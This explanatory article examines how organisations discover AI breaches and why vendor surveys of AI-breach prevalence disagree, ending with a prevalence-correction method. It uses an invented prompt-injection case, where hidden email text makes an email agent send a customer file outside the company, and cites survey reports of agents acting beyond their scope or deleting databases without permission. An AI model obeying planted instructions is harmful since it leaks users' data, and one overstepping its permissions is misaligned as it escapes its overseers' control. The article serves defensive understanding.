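# How organisations discover AI breaches, and why many do not look

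## What counts as an AI breach, and how breaches come to light

An AI breach is unauthorised access to, or misuse of, an AI system or the data and accounts that the system can reach. Counts of AI breaches are new. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition in a twenty-year series to measure them. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study for IBM, which sells security products. The institute interviewed people at 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. Surveys disagree widely on how common AI breaches are, partly because they count different things and partly because organisations can report only what they have noticed.

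Brackley Freight, an invented company, gives its sales staff an email assistant. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools and accounts. It reads the mailbox, searches the shared drive and sends messages for the salesperson. An email arrives that looks like a request for a quote. It also contains instructions, in white type on a white background, to find the customer file and email it to an outside address. The assistant does not reliably separate its user's requests from text it is processing, so it sends the file. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's interest.

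The assistant used permissions that Brackley had granted it, and nobody stole a password or installed malware. The mail server logged the email as one outgoing message among thousands. That log entry is telemetry, the records a system produces about its own activity. For an AI agent, these can include prompts and tool calls as well as log-ins. Telemetry helps only if somebody uses it. Monitoring means collecting it continuously, with rules that raise alerts and people or systems that act on them. A search is a deliberate, time-limited effort to find existing breaches or unknown systems, such as two weeks spent going through old mail logs. Brackley did neither, and learned of the leak eleven weeks later, when a customer rang to ask how a stranger had got her bank details. Those 77 days were the dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery.

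If a pollster had called in week ten, Brackley would have honestly said that it had had no AI breach. The reported share is the percentage of surveyed organisations that say they had a breach, and the true share is the percentage that had one, whether or not they know it. The gap between them depends heavily on the detection rate, the probability that somebody notices a breach that occurred. Monitoring also has a false alarm rate, the probability that it flags harmless activity as a breach. Brackley would have depended less on detection if it had used architectural prevention, which means limits built into a system's permissions, connections and data flows that hold whether or not anyone notices an attack. For example, the planted instructions would have failed if the assistant had been unable to send files outside the company.

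### Four things that surveys mix

Many surveys ask about AI-related incidents, so the percentage they report may combine AI breaches with near misses, staff use of unapproved tools and attacks carried out with AI.

Some attackers target an AI model or application itself. In IBM's 2025 study, 13% of organisations reported such an attack, and a further 8% were unsure whether they had had one. The methods ranged from model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive training data by studying a model's answers, to tampering with the plug-ins and other software connected to the model. This connected software was the most common way in, accounting for 30% of cases. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which explains the following year's results, defines an "AI-related breach" as an attack on AI models or applications. That is much narrower than the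 phrase suggests, and leaks through unapproved tools may not count.

In cases like Brackley, an AI agent causes harm through its legitimate access. The agent works as built, with valid credentials, but somebody induces it to do something damaging. IBM has no separate category for this. Its 2025 study includes prompt injection among attacks on models and applications, at 17% of them, so Brackley would have been counted there. The distinction still matters because the damage depends on what the agent can reach, and IBM describes agents as identities that often hold elevated privileges and are hard to inventory. An intrusion can also begin as ordinary malware and continue through the victim's own AI tools. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response business, describes a credential stealer named QUIETVAULT that looked for AI command-line tools on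 machines it had already infected. It then ran prompts through them to find access tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that programmers use to keep and share code.

Data can also leave an organisation through shadow AI, meaning AI tools or agents used there without its approval or knowledge. No attacker is involved when a Brackley clerk pastes the customer file into a personal chatbot account. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools case records from almost a hundred contributors, gives some idea of how common such use is. (Verizon, a telecommunications company, also sells security services.) The report found that 67% of users reached AI services from their work devices through non-corporate accounts. In its records from data loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive material leaving a company, shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious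 action by insiders. People submitted source code more than any other material.

These are policy violations, and most of them presumably harmed nobody. Using an unapproved tool is an AI-related incident, and it becomes an AI breach when the data reach somebody with no right to them. Companies can apply even that distinction differently. If the chatbot's provider keeps the clerk's file on its servers, one company will call it a leak and another will not, and the answers to a yes-or-no survey question don't show this difference.

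The remaining event is an ordinary attack carried out with AI, such as a phishing email written by a language model or a call to the help desk in a faked voice. The term AI breach does not cover it unless the target is also an AI system. The victim may own no AI, and the usual defences apply, such as checking a caller's identity before resetting a password. Victims also have difficulty counting these attacks, because a well-written phishing email does not show whether a person or a model wrote it.

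Combining breaches that use AI with breaches that target AI produces misleading numbers. The latest edition of IBM's report covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) announced in the headline of its press release that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", and in the line below that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The first figure is the share of malicious breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, while the second counts organisations whose AI systems were targeted. Neither figure measures how common AI breaches are among organisations in general, because every organisation in the sample had already had a breach.

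The trend in AI-enabled attacks is also unclear. IBM reported a 56% increase over the previous year, which matches a rise from 16% to 25%. But it described the 16% as a share of all breaches and the 25% as a share of malicious breaches, which made up only 51% of the total in the 2025 study. If both descriptions are exact and the malicious share stayed about the same, AI-enabled attacks fell from 16% of all breaches to roughly 13%. More likely, one of the descriptions is imprecise.

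Evidence from investigated cases also supports a separate count. Verizon found that attackers used AI mostly for well-known techniques; fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Kutscher (2026) attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to "fundamental human and systemic failures" and declined to call 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Both findings are about 2025, and Verizon's team noted that AI-assisted discovery of software flaws had grown since its data ended in November of that year.

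### Vulnerability, near miss, incident, breach

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone ever does. Brackley had one from the day it installed the assistant, because any agent that reads mail from strangers and can send files to strangers has one by design. A near miss is an attack or error that fails just before it causes harm. Brackley would have had a near miss if the planted instructions had arrived and the assistant had tried to send the file, but a size limit on attachments had blocked the message.

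Verizon defines the other two terms and applies the definitions case by case. An incident is a security event that "compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset". A breach is an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, so potential exposure is not enough. "AI breach" is wider in one respect, because it includes misuse. If the planted text had made Brackley's assistant delete invoices, that would be an AI breach, but Verizon would record only an incident.

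Counting incidents instead of breaches can nearly triple a total. In financial services and insurance, Verizon logged 3,809 incidents, of which 1,300 (about a third) were breaches. In healthcare, it logged 1,492 incidents, of which 1,438 (96%) were breaches. Verizon warns that reporting rules differ between industries, which may well explain much of the contrast. Still, when a bank and a hospital answer a question about "incidents", they are describing very different mixes of events.

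Survey reports are often less precise. In 2025, IBM asked, "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?", meaning unapproved AI tools, and 20% answered yes. The same publication also describes that figure as the share of organisations that suffered a breach because of shadow AI, and in another place as a share of breaches.

Organisations also need records to confirm a breach. Mandiant describes how intruders clear system logs, so that investigators cannot establish what was taken and organisations have to assume the worst and disclose a theft they cannot prove. Two companies might classify the same event differently, one as an incident and the other as a breach, depending on which kept its logs.

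### Four routes to discovery

An organisation may discover a breach when its own monitoring raises an alert, or when its staff search for traces of one and find them. It may also be told by an outsider, such as a customer (as at Brackley), a security researcher or the police. The attacker may also announce the breach, usually with a ransom demand.

Mandiant and IBM both publish figures on how breaches of all kinds are discovered. Both put monitoring and search in a single internal category, so neither shows how many discoveries came from an alert and how many from somebody deciding to look.

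| Cases | Found internally | Outsider gave notice | Attacker announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all 2025 investigations | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Mandiant, ransomware only | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| IBM, all breaches, 2025 study | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| IBM, shadow AI breaches, 2025 study | 57% | 31% | 12% |

Mandiant draws on its own investigations and IBM on interviews, but both found that organisations discover only about half of these breaches themselves. That share rose from 43% a year earlier in Mandiant's data and from 42% in IBM's. In Mandiant's cases, the rise was matched by a fall in the share reported by outsiders, from 43% to 34%, while the share disclosed by attackers stayed at about 14%.

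Only the shadow AI row concerns AI. Its result looks encouraging, but it covers about 120 organisations, few enough that the seven-point gap could be chance. There may also be a selection effect, because an outsider who finds stolen data for sale cannot know that it escaped through an unapproved chatbot. The cases labelled as shadow AI will therefore tend to be those the organisation investigated itself.

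Mandiant's median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11, but it is far lower than a decade ago. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 146 days for 2015 and 10 for 2023. Mandiant attributes the recent rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false pretences. Both groups try to stay hidden, and each had a median of 122 days. Ransomware crews, by contrast, have to tell the victim about the attack to collect a ransom. A short dwell time can therefore mean either that the defenders found the attack quickly or that the attacker revealed it to demand payment.

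Intrusions also seem to come to light sooner when the organisation detects them itself. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports a median of nine days in those cases, and 25 days when an outsider notified the organisation. Mandiant's executive edition does not split the median this way, so both figures rest on press coverage for now.

IBM's comparable figure is much higher, at an average of 181 days to identify a breach in the 2025 study, and 185 where shadow AI was involved. Part of the gap arises because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. If nine intrusions last 14 days each and a tenth lasts 393, which is the average Mandiant found for cases involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, the median is still 14 but the mean is about 52. The rest of the gap probably reflects different kinds of cases. Mandiant looks at targeted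 attacks, whereas about half of IBM's breaches came from human error or IT failure, where there is no intruder to trip an alarm or demand money.

All of these figures leave out breaches that nobody found. Mandiant can investigate only breaches that have already been discovered, and only for organisations that hire it. Its 52% is therefore a share of discovered breaches and doesn't directly measure the detection rate. If another 100 breaches went unnoticed for every 100 in Mandiant's files, organisations would have caught 26% of all breaches themselves, but the published figure would still be 52%. Median dwell time leaves out undiscovered intrusions too, because they have no discovery date. Better detection can even raise the median for a while, because a company that searches its systems for the first time and finds a two-year-old intrusion adds a very long case to the data.

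## How many organisations say they have had an AI breach

Published figures range from 13% to 95%. The lowest is from IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) put the share at more than 20%. The highest comes from a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, a security software company. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the survey found "AI agent insider risk" at 95% of their companies. A risk need not be a breach, or even an event, so the 13% and 95% figures barely conflict. Much of the disagreement among surveys, though not all, arises because they measure different things.

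HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, has asked about AI breaches in three surveys. In the first, 77% of 150 IT security and data science leaders had identified breaches of their AI in the past year, according to BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024). In the second, HiddenLayer (2024) put the figure at 74% of 250 IT leaders. That announcement is dated March 2024, evidently a slip for 2025, because it covers breaches in the whole of 2024. The third survey also had 250 respondents, and HiddenLayer (2026) announced how many did not know whether they had had a breach, but not how many said they had.

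Other surveys ask only about AI agents. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports 65% among 418 IT and security professionals surveyed in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Gravitee, whose products manage agents, reports 88% among 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports a much lower figure, 18%, from the technology news outlet's own survey of 107 enterprises.

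The broadest survey questions count almost any incident related to AI. In Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), 54% of the 1,042 security and IT professionals surveyed reported a confirmed AI-related incident. Check Point sells firewalls and other security products, and the research publisher Cybersecurity Insiders ran the survey. *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) covers a survey of 750 enterprise leaders by Osterman Research and AvePoint, which sells data-management software. In that survey, 88.4% reported an AI security incident.

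| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Wording | Reported an incident | Unable to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | July 2025 | 600 organisations, all with a data breach | Breach of AI models or applications | 13% | 8% |
| IBM | July 2026 | 602 organisations, all with a data breach | Breach targeting AI models or applications | Over 20% | – |
| HiddenLayer, reported by BetaNews | March 2024 | 150 IT security and data science leaders | "Identified breaches to their AI", past year | 77% | – |
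| HiddenLayer | March 2025 | 250 IT leaders | "Definitely knowing they had an AI breach" in 2024 | 74% | – |
| HiddenLayer | March 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | AI security breach, past 12 months | – | 31% |
| Check Point | May 2026 | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Most significant generative AI incident, no time limit | 54% | 24% (suspected, unconfirmed) |
| Token Security, with the Cloud Security Alliance | April 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | AI agent-related incident, past 12 months | 65% | – |
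| Gravitee | 2026 | 750 technology executives | "Experienced or suspected" agent security or privacy incident, past 12 months | 88% (includes suspected) | Merged with yes |
| AvePoint, reported by Mitchell | June 2026 | 750 enterprise leaders | At least one AI-related security incident, past year | 88.4% | – |
| VentureBeat (own survey) | June 2026 | 107 enterprises with over 100 staff | Confirmed agent security incident | 18% (a further 36% had near misses) | At most 4% |

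A dash means that the announcement or article gives no figure.

### What respondents counted

Suppose Brackley Freight had never had its email leak, and the worst thing its manager had found all year was a clerk using a personal chatbot at work. The manager could truthfully have reported an incident in Check Point's survey, where the discovery of unauthorised or shadow AI use was the most common type of incident, at 41%. The manager would have answered no to IBM's question about AI models and applications. Unless the chatbot was an agent, the manager would also have answered no to the Cloud Security Alliance's question, which Token Security describes as covering incidents that involve "an AI agent or autonomous workflow".

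The second most common type in Check Point's survey was AI-generated content used in an attack, such as a phishing email or a deepfake (37%). Only the third type, sensitive data leaking to or through an AI service (32%), comes close to an AI breach. Respondents could choose more than one type, so subtracting the first two from the 54% would not give the number of AI breaches.

Cybersecurity Insiders asked, "What is the most significant GenAI-related security incident your organization has experienced?" Of the respondents, 8% described theirs as severe, 19% as moderate and 27% as minor. Excluding the minor incidents lowers the 54% to 27%, which is not far from IBM's latest figure.

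Gravitee counts plain malfunctions as well as breaches. Its examples of what agents had done include exposing confidential data, deleting databases without permission, and acting on "outdated or incomplete information". An agent that quotes last year's freight rates has made a mistake, perhaps an expensive one, but nobody has gained access to anything. HiddenLayer's announcements do not define "AI breach". In its second survey, 45% identified breaches from malware in AI models downloaded from public repositories. Some of those respondents may have caught the malware before anyone ran it, which would be a near miss.

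Even IBM's narrow category includes cases in which no data was compromised. IBM found that 60% of the AI-related security incidents led to compromised data and 31% to operational disruption. If the 60% applies to the 13% of organisations in this category, about 8% of the sample had data compromised through an attack on an AI model or application.

An academic survey from before the release of ChatGPT shows how much a broad question can include. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues gave an anonymous questionnaire to 139 people who worked with AI. They asked whether respondents had experienced a circumvention of an AI-based workflow, product or system, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. They then asked those 24 to describe what had happened.

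Only five of the 24, or 3.6% of the whole sample, described an attack on machine learning. Three were evasion, in which somebody alters an input so that a model misjudges it, and two were poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the data that a model learns from. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Five may be an overcount, because two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

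Nine of the remaining 19 left the description blank or wrote something too vague to classify. Six described data breaches, which the researchers assumed, but could not be sure, were unrelated to machine learning. Four described other problems, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The 3.6% figure is not an estimate of AI breaches as defined here, since some of the 15 data breaches and vague replies might also qualify. If all of them did, the share would be 14%. The survey also predates assistants that read mail and send files, so it can't be used to estimate how common such breaches are now. Still, only about a fifth of the yes answers clearly described what the researchers were studying, and the researchers learned this only because they asked for details. The current announcements give percentages without such descriptions.

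Grosse and colleagues took another precaution that survey sponsors could copy: they included a made-up attack among the real ones they asked people to rate for relevance. In the fake attack, a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it well below the others, but some still reported high concern about it. Without such a decoy, survey sponsors can't identify respondents who would call any technical-sounding threat serious.

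### Suspicions and near misses

Many headline figures count more than confirmed cases. VentureBeat's headline says that 54% of enterprises "have already had an AI agent incident", but that includes near misses, and the figure without them is 18%. A report by Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, a security company, found that 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (2026). That total combines nearly 29% where this had a measurable impact and 36% where it was a near miss.

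FusionAuth, which sells login software, also counted confirmed incidents separately. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* says 65% of FusionAuth's respondents had a confirmed "AI identity-related" incident and a further 23% had a near miss. Check Point's figure rises from 54% to 78% when suspected cases are included. Across these four surveys, including suspected incidents or near misses adds between 23 and 36 percentage points.

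Near misses are worth counting, but separately from breaches. Companies can report only the near misses they notice, so adding these to a breach figure makes watchful companies look worse than careless ones. Suspected breaches have the opposite problem, because they tend to come from companies that saw a sign of trouble but couldn't follow it up.

Separate survey answers also tend to be combined when results are repeated. Check Point's report gives the confirmed and suspected shares separately. The press release, Check Point's *AI Adoption Creates Critical Cloud Security Gaps for Enterprises* (2026), gives the combined 78% first and says the incidents happened "over the past year", although the question as printed has no time limit. Gravitee's announcement gives only a combined figure. If its respondents had split between confirmed and suspected in the same proportions as Check Point's, about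 61% would have had a confirmed incident, but that is a guess. ExtraHop, a network-security company, combined incidents with data exposures and near misses. *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the total as 85% of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders.

A single article may use both "incident" and "breach" for the same figure. Mitchell describes AvePoint's 88.4% as the share of organisations that have had an AI-related security incident, then quotes an AvePoint director who says almost nine in ten have had "an AI-related breach". Enterprise DNA (2026) says the same 88.4% covers only AI agents, and gives 89.5% for generative AI more broadly.

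Some of these numbers also coincide, which makes them look better supported than they are. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports a ServiceNow figure that matches Gravitee's and nearly matches AvePoint's. FusionAuth's total is also 88%, but it includes near misses, and Gravitee's includes suspected incidents. The figures that cluster at 65% also measure different things. The Cloud Security Alliance counted agent incidents, FusionAuth counted confirmed identity incidents, and Cequence counted agents that overstepped their scope, mostly without harm.

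Reposts can introduce more errors. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* attributes VentureBeat's finding to Gravitee and to a survey of over 900 people. VentureBeat surveyed 107 people and warned that its result was "a directional signal rather than a precise measurement".

### Who answered, and about what period

IBM studied only organisations that had a data breach, so the figure for organisations in general is probably lower. For example, if 40% of organisations had a data breach in a given year, and only those had AI breaches, IBM's 13% would equal about 5% of all organisations. The 40% is hypothetical, but any realistic figure would also give a result below 13%.

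IBM's figures in the table are less than a third of those from most of the other sponsors, even though its sample includes only breached organisations, which should push the share up. Its narrower question probably explains much of the difference. The Ponemon Institute's method may also contribute, because it interviews people about a breach they have been through, which takes more thought than ticking a box in an online form.

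The rise from 13% to over 20% is larger than chance would normally produce between two samples of 600. It may reflect more attacks, or it may be that more organisations now know whether they have had a breach, since the 13% who said yes in 2025 and the 8% who were unsure add up to 21%. IBM's 2026 announcement doesn't say how many were unsure, so both explanations remain possible.

The other surveys mostly depend on people who choose to take part. VentureBeat acknowledges that its sample is self-selected. Cybersecurity Insiders recruited from its own community of more than 600,000 security professionals and states a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points, the standard figure for 1,042 people picked at random. That margin accounts for chance differences between random samples, but not for the possibility that people with an incident to report are more willing to answer.

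Nine people whom Grosse and colleagues contacted looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had no exposure to the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. They presumably had few attacks to report, so their absence might raise the share of respondents reporting attacks. One more person refused on grounds of confidentiality, which might lower that share.

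Larger organisations are also more likely to report an incident or near miss. In VentureBeat's survey, 49% of companies with 101 to 1,000 employees had one, compared with 63% of larger companies. Part of the difference arises because the surveys measure whether an organisation had at least one incident, and a large organisation has more systems in which one could occur. The companies in HiddenLayer's first survey had an average of 1,689 AI models in production, according to BetaNews. If every company had that many, and each model had the same independent risk, a yearly risk of only about one in 1,150 per model would give a company a 77% chance of at least one breach. Most companies can therefore have an AI breach even when a breach of any particular model is rare.

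The length of time a survey covers also affects the share of organisations reporting an incident. Kroll, a risk advisory firm, found that 76% of businesses had experienced a security incident involving AI applications or models over a two-year period. If the risk was the same in both years and independent of earlier incidents, about 51% would have had an incident in a single year. If the same companies have incidents every year, the annual figure could be as high as 76%. IBM asks about the same kind of target in almost the same words, and its sample should produce a higher share than Kroll's, but its figure is much lower. Kroll's longer period explains only part of that gap.

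### HiddenLayer's shifting baseline

HiddenLayer is the only sponsor here with results from three editions, but it is unclear whether its figure rose or fell between the first two. Its second announcement said that 74% of organisations definitely knew of an AI breach, "up from 67% reporting the same last year", but the figure published the year before was 77%. The announcement's headline said that AI breaches were on the rise, which fits the seven-point increase from 67% but not the three-point fall from 77%.

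The word "definitely" may offer an innocent explanation for the discrepancy. HiddenLayer's 2026 announcement groups together people who call shadow AI a "definite or probable problem", so the company uses that scale for at least one question. If the first survey used it for breaches, 67% may have said "definitely" and another 10% "probably". HiddenLayer gave no explanation in the announcement, and a simple error is also possible. Either way, the samples of 150 and 250 people were too small to show whether reported breaches rose or fell, since chance alone could produce either a three-point fall or a seven-point rise.

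A second baseline is also doubtful. The 2026 announcement says the share of organisations with a shadow AI problem rose from 61% in 2025 to 76%. But in the 2025 edition, 72% flagged shadow AI as a major risk. The 61% figure appeared in the 2024 edition, as the share that acknowledged a problem with "shadow IT", an older term for any unapproved technology. The questions may have differed, but if the comparison uses the 2024 figure, the rise took two years rather than one.

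The third edition also has two sample sizes. The announcement gives 250 leaders, while the report's web page, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), gives more than 500 security professionals. Neither gives the share that said yes. Since 31% did not know (which the announcement wrongly describes as "over a third"), at most 69% can have reported a breach, which is below the previous year's 74%. Either fewer organisations were having breaches or, more plausibly, more of them admitted that they couldn't tell.

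### What the sponsors sell

Survey sponsors tend to count the kind of event their products address. Token Security sells control over agents and paid for a survey about agents. FusionAuth sells login software and asked about identity. HiddenLayer sells a scanner for downloaded models, and malware in those models is the top cause on its list. This can happen without anyone inventing answers, because a company writes questions about the problem it knows best and its marketing department then picks the most alarming result for the headline.

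Two surveys from the Cloud Security Alliance suggest that a sponsor's interests only partly explain a survey's results. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the alliance published for Zenity, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The figure was 65% in the alliance's survey for Token Security, published five days later. Both sponsors sell security for AI agents, so they had the same commercial reason to want a high figure. If both samples had about 400 people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points, so the wording of the questions, the choice of respondents or both must have made a difference of at least ten points.

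The survey for Token Security has another odd result. The alliance says that no respondent reported "zero material business impact" from agent incidents. Read literally, that means agents materially harmed 65% of organisations in a single year and never caused a harmless incident. VentureBeat, by contrast, found two near misses for every confirmed incident. Perhaps the alliance's respondents reported only incidents that did damage, but then 65% is surprisingly high.

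Vendor sponsorship doesn't reliably produce a high number either. IBM sells security products and publishes the lowest share in the table. VentureBeat, which doesn't sell security products, found that 18% of companies had confirmed incidents, while FusionAuth found 65%. Both surveys separated confirmed incidents from near misses in a similar way. The comparison fits the suspicion that vendors' surveys produce higher numbers, but VentureBeat's 18% is only 19 of 107 companies, and FusionAuth asked about identity rather than agents. A more careful test would give one sample the same questionnaire under two sponsors' names.

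### Organisations that cannot say

The share of respondents who cannot say whether they had an AI breach varies almost as much as the share who say yes. It was 8% in IBM's 2025 survey and 31% in HiddenLayer's 2026 survey. In VentureBeat's survey, at most 4% either did not track such events or ran no agents in production. FusionAuth's three categories add up to 100%, so its results include no separate group of unsure respondents.

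Some of this must come from the answers that surveys offer. A respondent who knows of no incident, and finds no box for "don't know", will probably tick "no". In Check Point's survey, 22% chose "No known incident", which covers companies that searched thoroughly and found nothing as well as companies that never looked. The 24% who suspected an incident are a separate group, because they must have seen some sign of one. Check Point says they lacked the telemetry to confirm it, which may well be true, but they reported only that their suspicion was unconfirmed.

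IBM's figure is also low because the organisations in its sample had recently had data breaches. Many would have had investigators going through their systems afterwards, so they were better placed than most to know whether an AI model had been among the targets. HiddenLayer's respondents had no such experience in common, so its 31% is probably more typical of ordinary companies, although it comes from one sponsor's survey of 250 people.

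ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure technology, surveyed 681 professionals in Europe in February 2026. Of these, 35% could not say whether their organisation had been hit by an AI-powered cyberattack. This figure is not directly comparable with HiddenLayer's, which covers breaches of AI systems rather than attacks carried out with AI.

Readers might easily confuse the two, because ISACA's announcement moves from the 35% to staff who use AI without authorisation. Its chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, says that businesses' failure to see where AI is in use makes their exposure "significantly worse". That may be true, but an inventory of a company's own AI tools would not reveal what software an attacker had used. ISACA also has a commercial interest, since it uses the announcement to recommend its own qualification in AI risk. The 35% is useful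 evidence that attacks with AI are hard to recognise, but it should not be counted as a share of organisations that cannot tell whether they had an AI breach.

### What investigators saw in 2025

The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 professionals in January 2026 about the previous twelve months, almost exactly the period covered by Mandiant's latest review. Kutscher drew on more than 500,000 hours of investigations when he judged that 2025 was not the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), intruders most often got in by exploiting software flaws (32% of cases), followed by voice phishing (11%). Attacks on AI systems do not appear among the leading routes.

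Most of the incidents that surveys count could have happened without changing Mandiant's judgement, even though 65% of organisations in one survey had an agent incident. The targeted attacks that Mandiant investigates would not include a clerk's use of a personal chatbot or an agent that deleted a database by mistake. Companies also tend to call in outside investigators for serious cases, and half of the confirmed incidents in Check Point's survey were minor.

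That judgement is stronger evidence of how the serious intrusions began than the surveys are, because investigators examined the systems rather than relying on one person's memory or choice of words. It is weaker evidence about AI breaches as a whole, because a company that has noticed nothing, like Brackley before its customer rang, has no reason to call an investigator.

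## What reported breaches reveal about the true number

Surveys and investigators both miss breaches that nobody noticed. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with infections, because a screening test misses some infected people and flags some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out how to correct it. Their formula applies equally well to breaches, but it requires the rates of both kinds of error, which nobody has measured for AI breaches. Without those rates it can't give the true share, but it can show how far that share could lie from the reported one and rule out some interpretations of the surveys.

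### From the reported share to the true share

Take 100 freight companies like Brackley and suppose that 40 of them had an AI breach last year. If the detection rate is 50%, 20 of the 40 know about it. The other 60 had no breach, but with a false alarm rate of 10%, six of them think they did. If everybody answers honestly, 26 companies say yes. In general:

reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

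Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the freight companies, that is (26 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 40%, as it should be. Epidemiologists call the detection rate sensitivity and replace the false alarm rate with specificity, which is one minus that rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in those terms in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

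In a survey, both rates describe whole organisations rather than single events. A company with several breaches needs to notice only one of them to answer yes correctly. If it had three breaches and a 30% chance of noticing each, it would have a 66% chance of noticing at least one.

Suppose a survey reports that 20% of organisations had a breach. The true share depends heavily on the two error rates:

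| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Calculation | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 20 ÷ 90 | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 20 ÷ 30 | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | (20 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) | 12.5% |
| 30% | 10% | (20 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) | 50% |
| 90% | 20% | (20 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) | 0% |

People who argue that breaches go unnoticed usually have the second row in mind. The third and fifth rows deserve as much attention, because a loosely worded survey question raises the false alarm rate even if every company's monitoring is perfect. For example, a manager might count a clerk's use of a personal chatbot as a breach.

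False alarms distort a survey's estimate most when breaches are rare. If 2% of organisations had a breach, 90% of those reported it, and 10% of the rest reported one by mistake, 11.6% of all organisations would report a breach, and fewer than one in six of those reports would be right. The survey by Grosse and colleagues may have had a similar problem. If the 19 yes answers that did not clearly describe an attack on machine learning were all mistaken, which is not certain, the false alarm rate was about 14%.

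The reported share rules out some combinations of error rates. It is an average of the detection rate and the false alarm rate, weighted by the true share, so it must lie between them. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, the reported share is 30%, so if the false alarm rate is below 30%, the detection rate must be at least 30%.

A vendor that reports one of the highest survey figures can't easily also argue that companies rarely notice incidents. For 88.4% of companies to report an incident, as in AvePoint's survey, at least that share of affected companies must have noticed one, or a similar proportion of unaffected companies must have wrongly reported one. The figure and the argument can both be right only if "incident" includes things that are easy to notice, such as staff using unapproved tools, and then the figure is weak evidence about breaches.

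The formula cannot be used when the two rates are equal, because it then divides by zero. If a question is so vague that companies with and without a breach are equally likely to say yes, the answers contain no information about the true share.

### How well anybody needs to know the error rates

Edwards and colleagues use a medical case to show how sensitive the result can be. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, researchers had compared a rapid test common in the region with a more reliable laboratory test. The rapid test caught 208 of 221 infections (94%) and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people (3%).

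With those error rates, the estimated prevalence falls from 5.3% to 2.4%, because a 3% false alarm rate would produce about seven false positives among the 225, more than half of the 12. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the estimate's variance arises because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

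The equivalent for AI breaches would be to have investigators examine the systems of a random sample of organisations, including those that had answered no. None of the AI surveys discussed above reports such a check. Without one, an analyst can only try a range of plausible error rates and see how the estimate changes, as in the table. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of information about error rates is perhaps the main reason researchers seldom use the estimator.

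Respondents may also know about a breach and not report it. If only some of those who believe they had a breach will admit it, the analyst has to divide the reported share by the fraction who will before using the formula. If 80% will admit it, a reported share of 20% becomes 25%. The true share rises from 22% to 28% in the first row of the table, and from 67% to 83% in the second.

The Bank of Italy has made a correction of this kind for cyber attacks in general. In its surveys of industrial and service firms, 30.3% reported at least some damage from an attack between September 2015 and September 2016. *Cyber Attacks* (Biancotti, 2017) corrected for respondents who were unwilling to report attacks or unable to detect them, and put the share at 45.2%. The correction also raised the affected firms' share of all employees from 35.6% to 56%.

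If there were no false alarms, those figures imply that a firm damaged by an attack had about a 67% chance of both noticing and admitting it. The rate is probably lower for AI breaches, because the Italian survey asked about attacks that did damage, and a firm is more likely to notice damage than a file being quietly emailed out.

### Why a reported share rises

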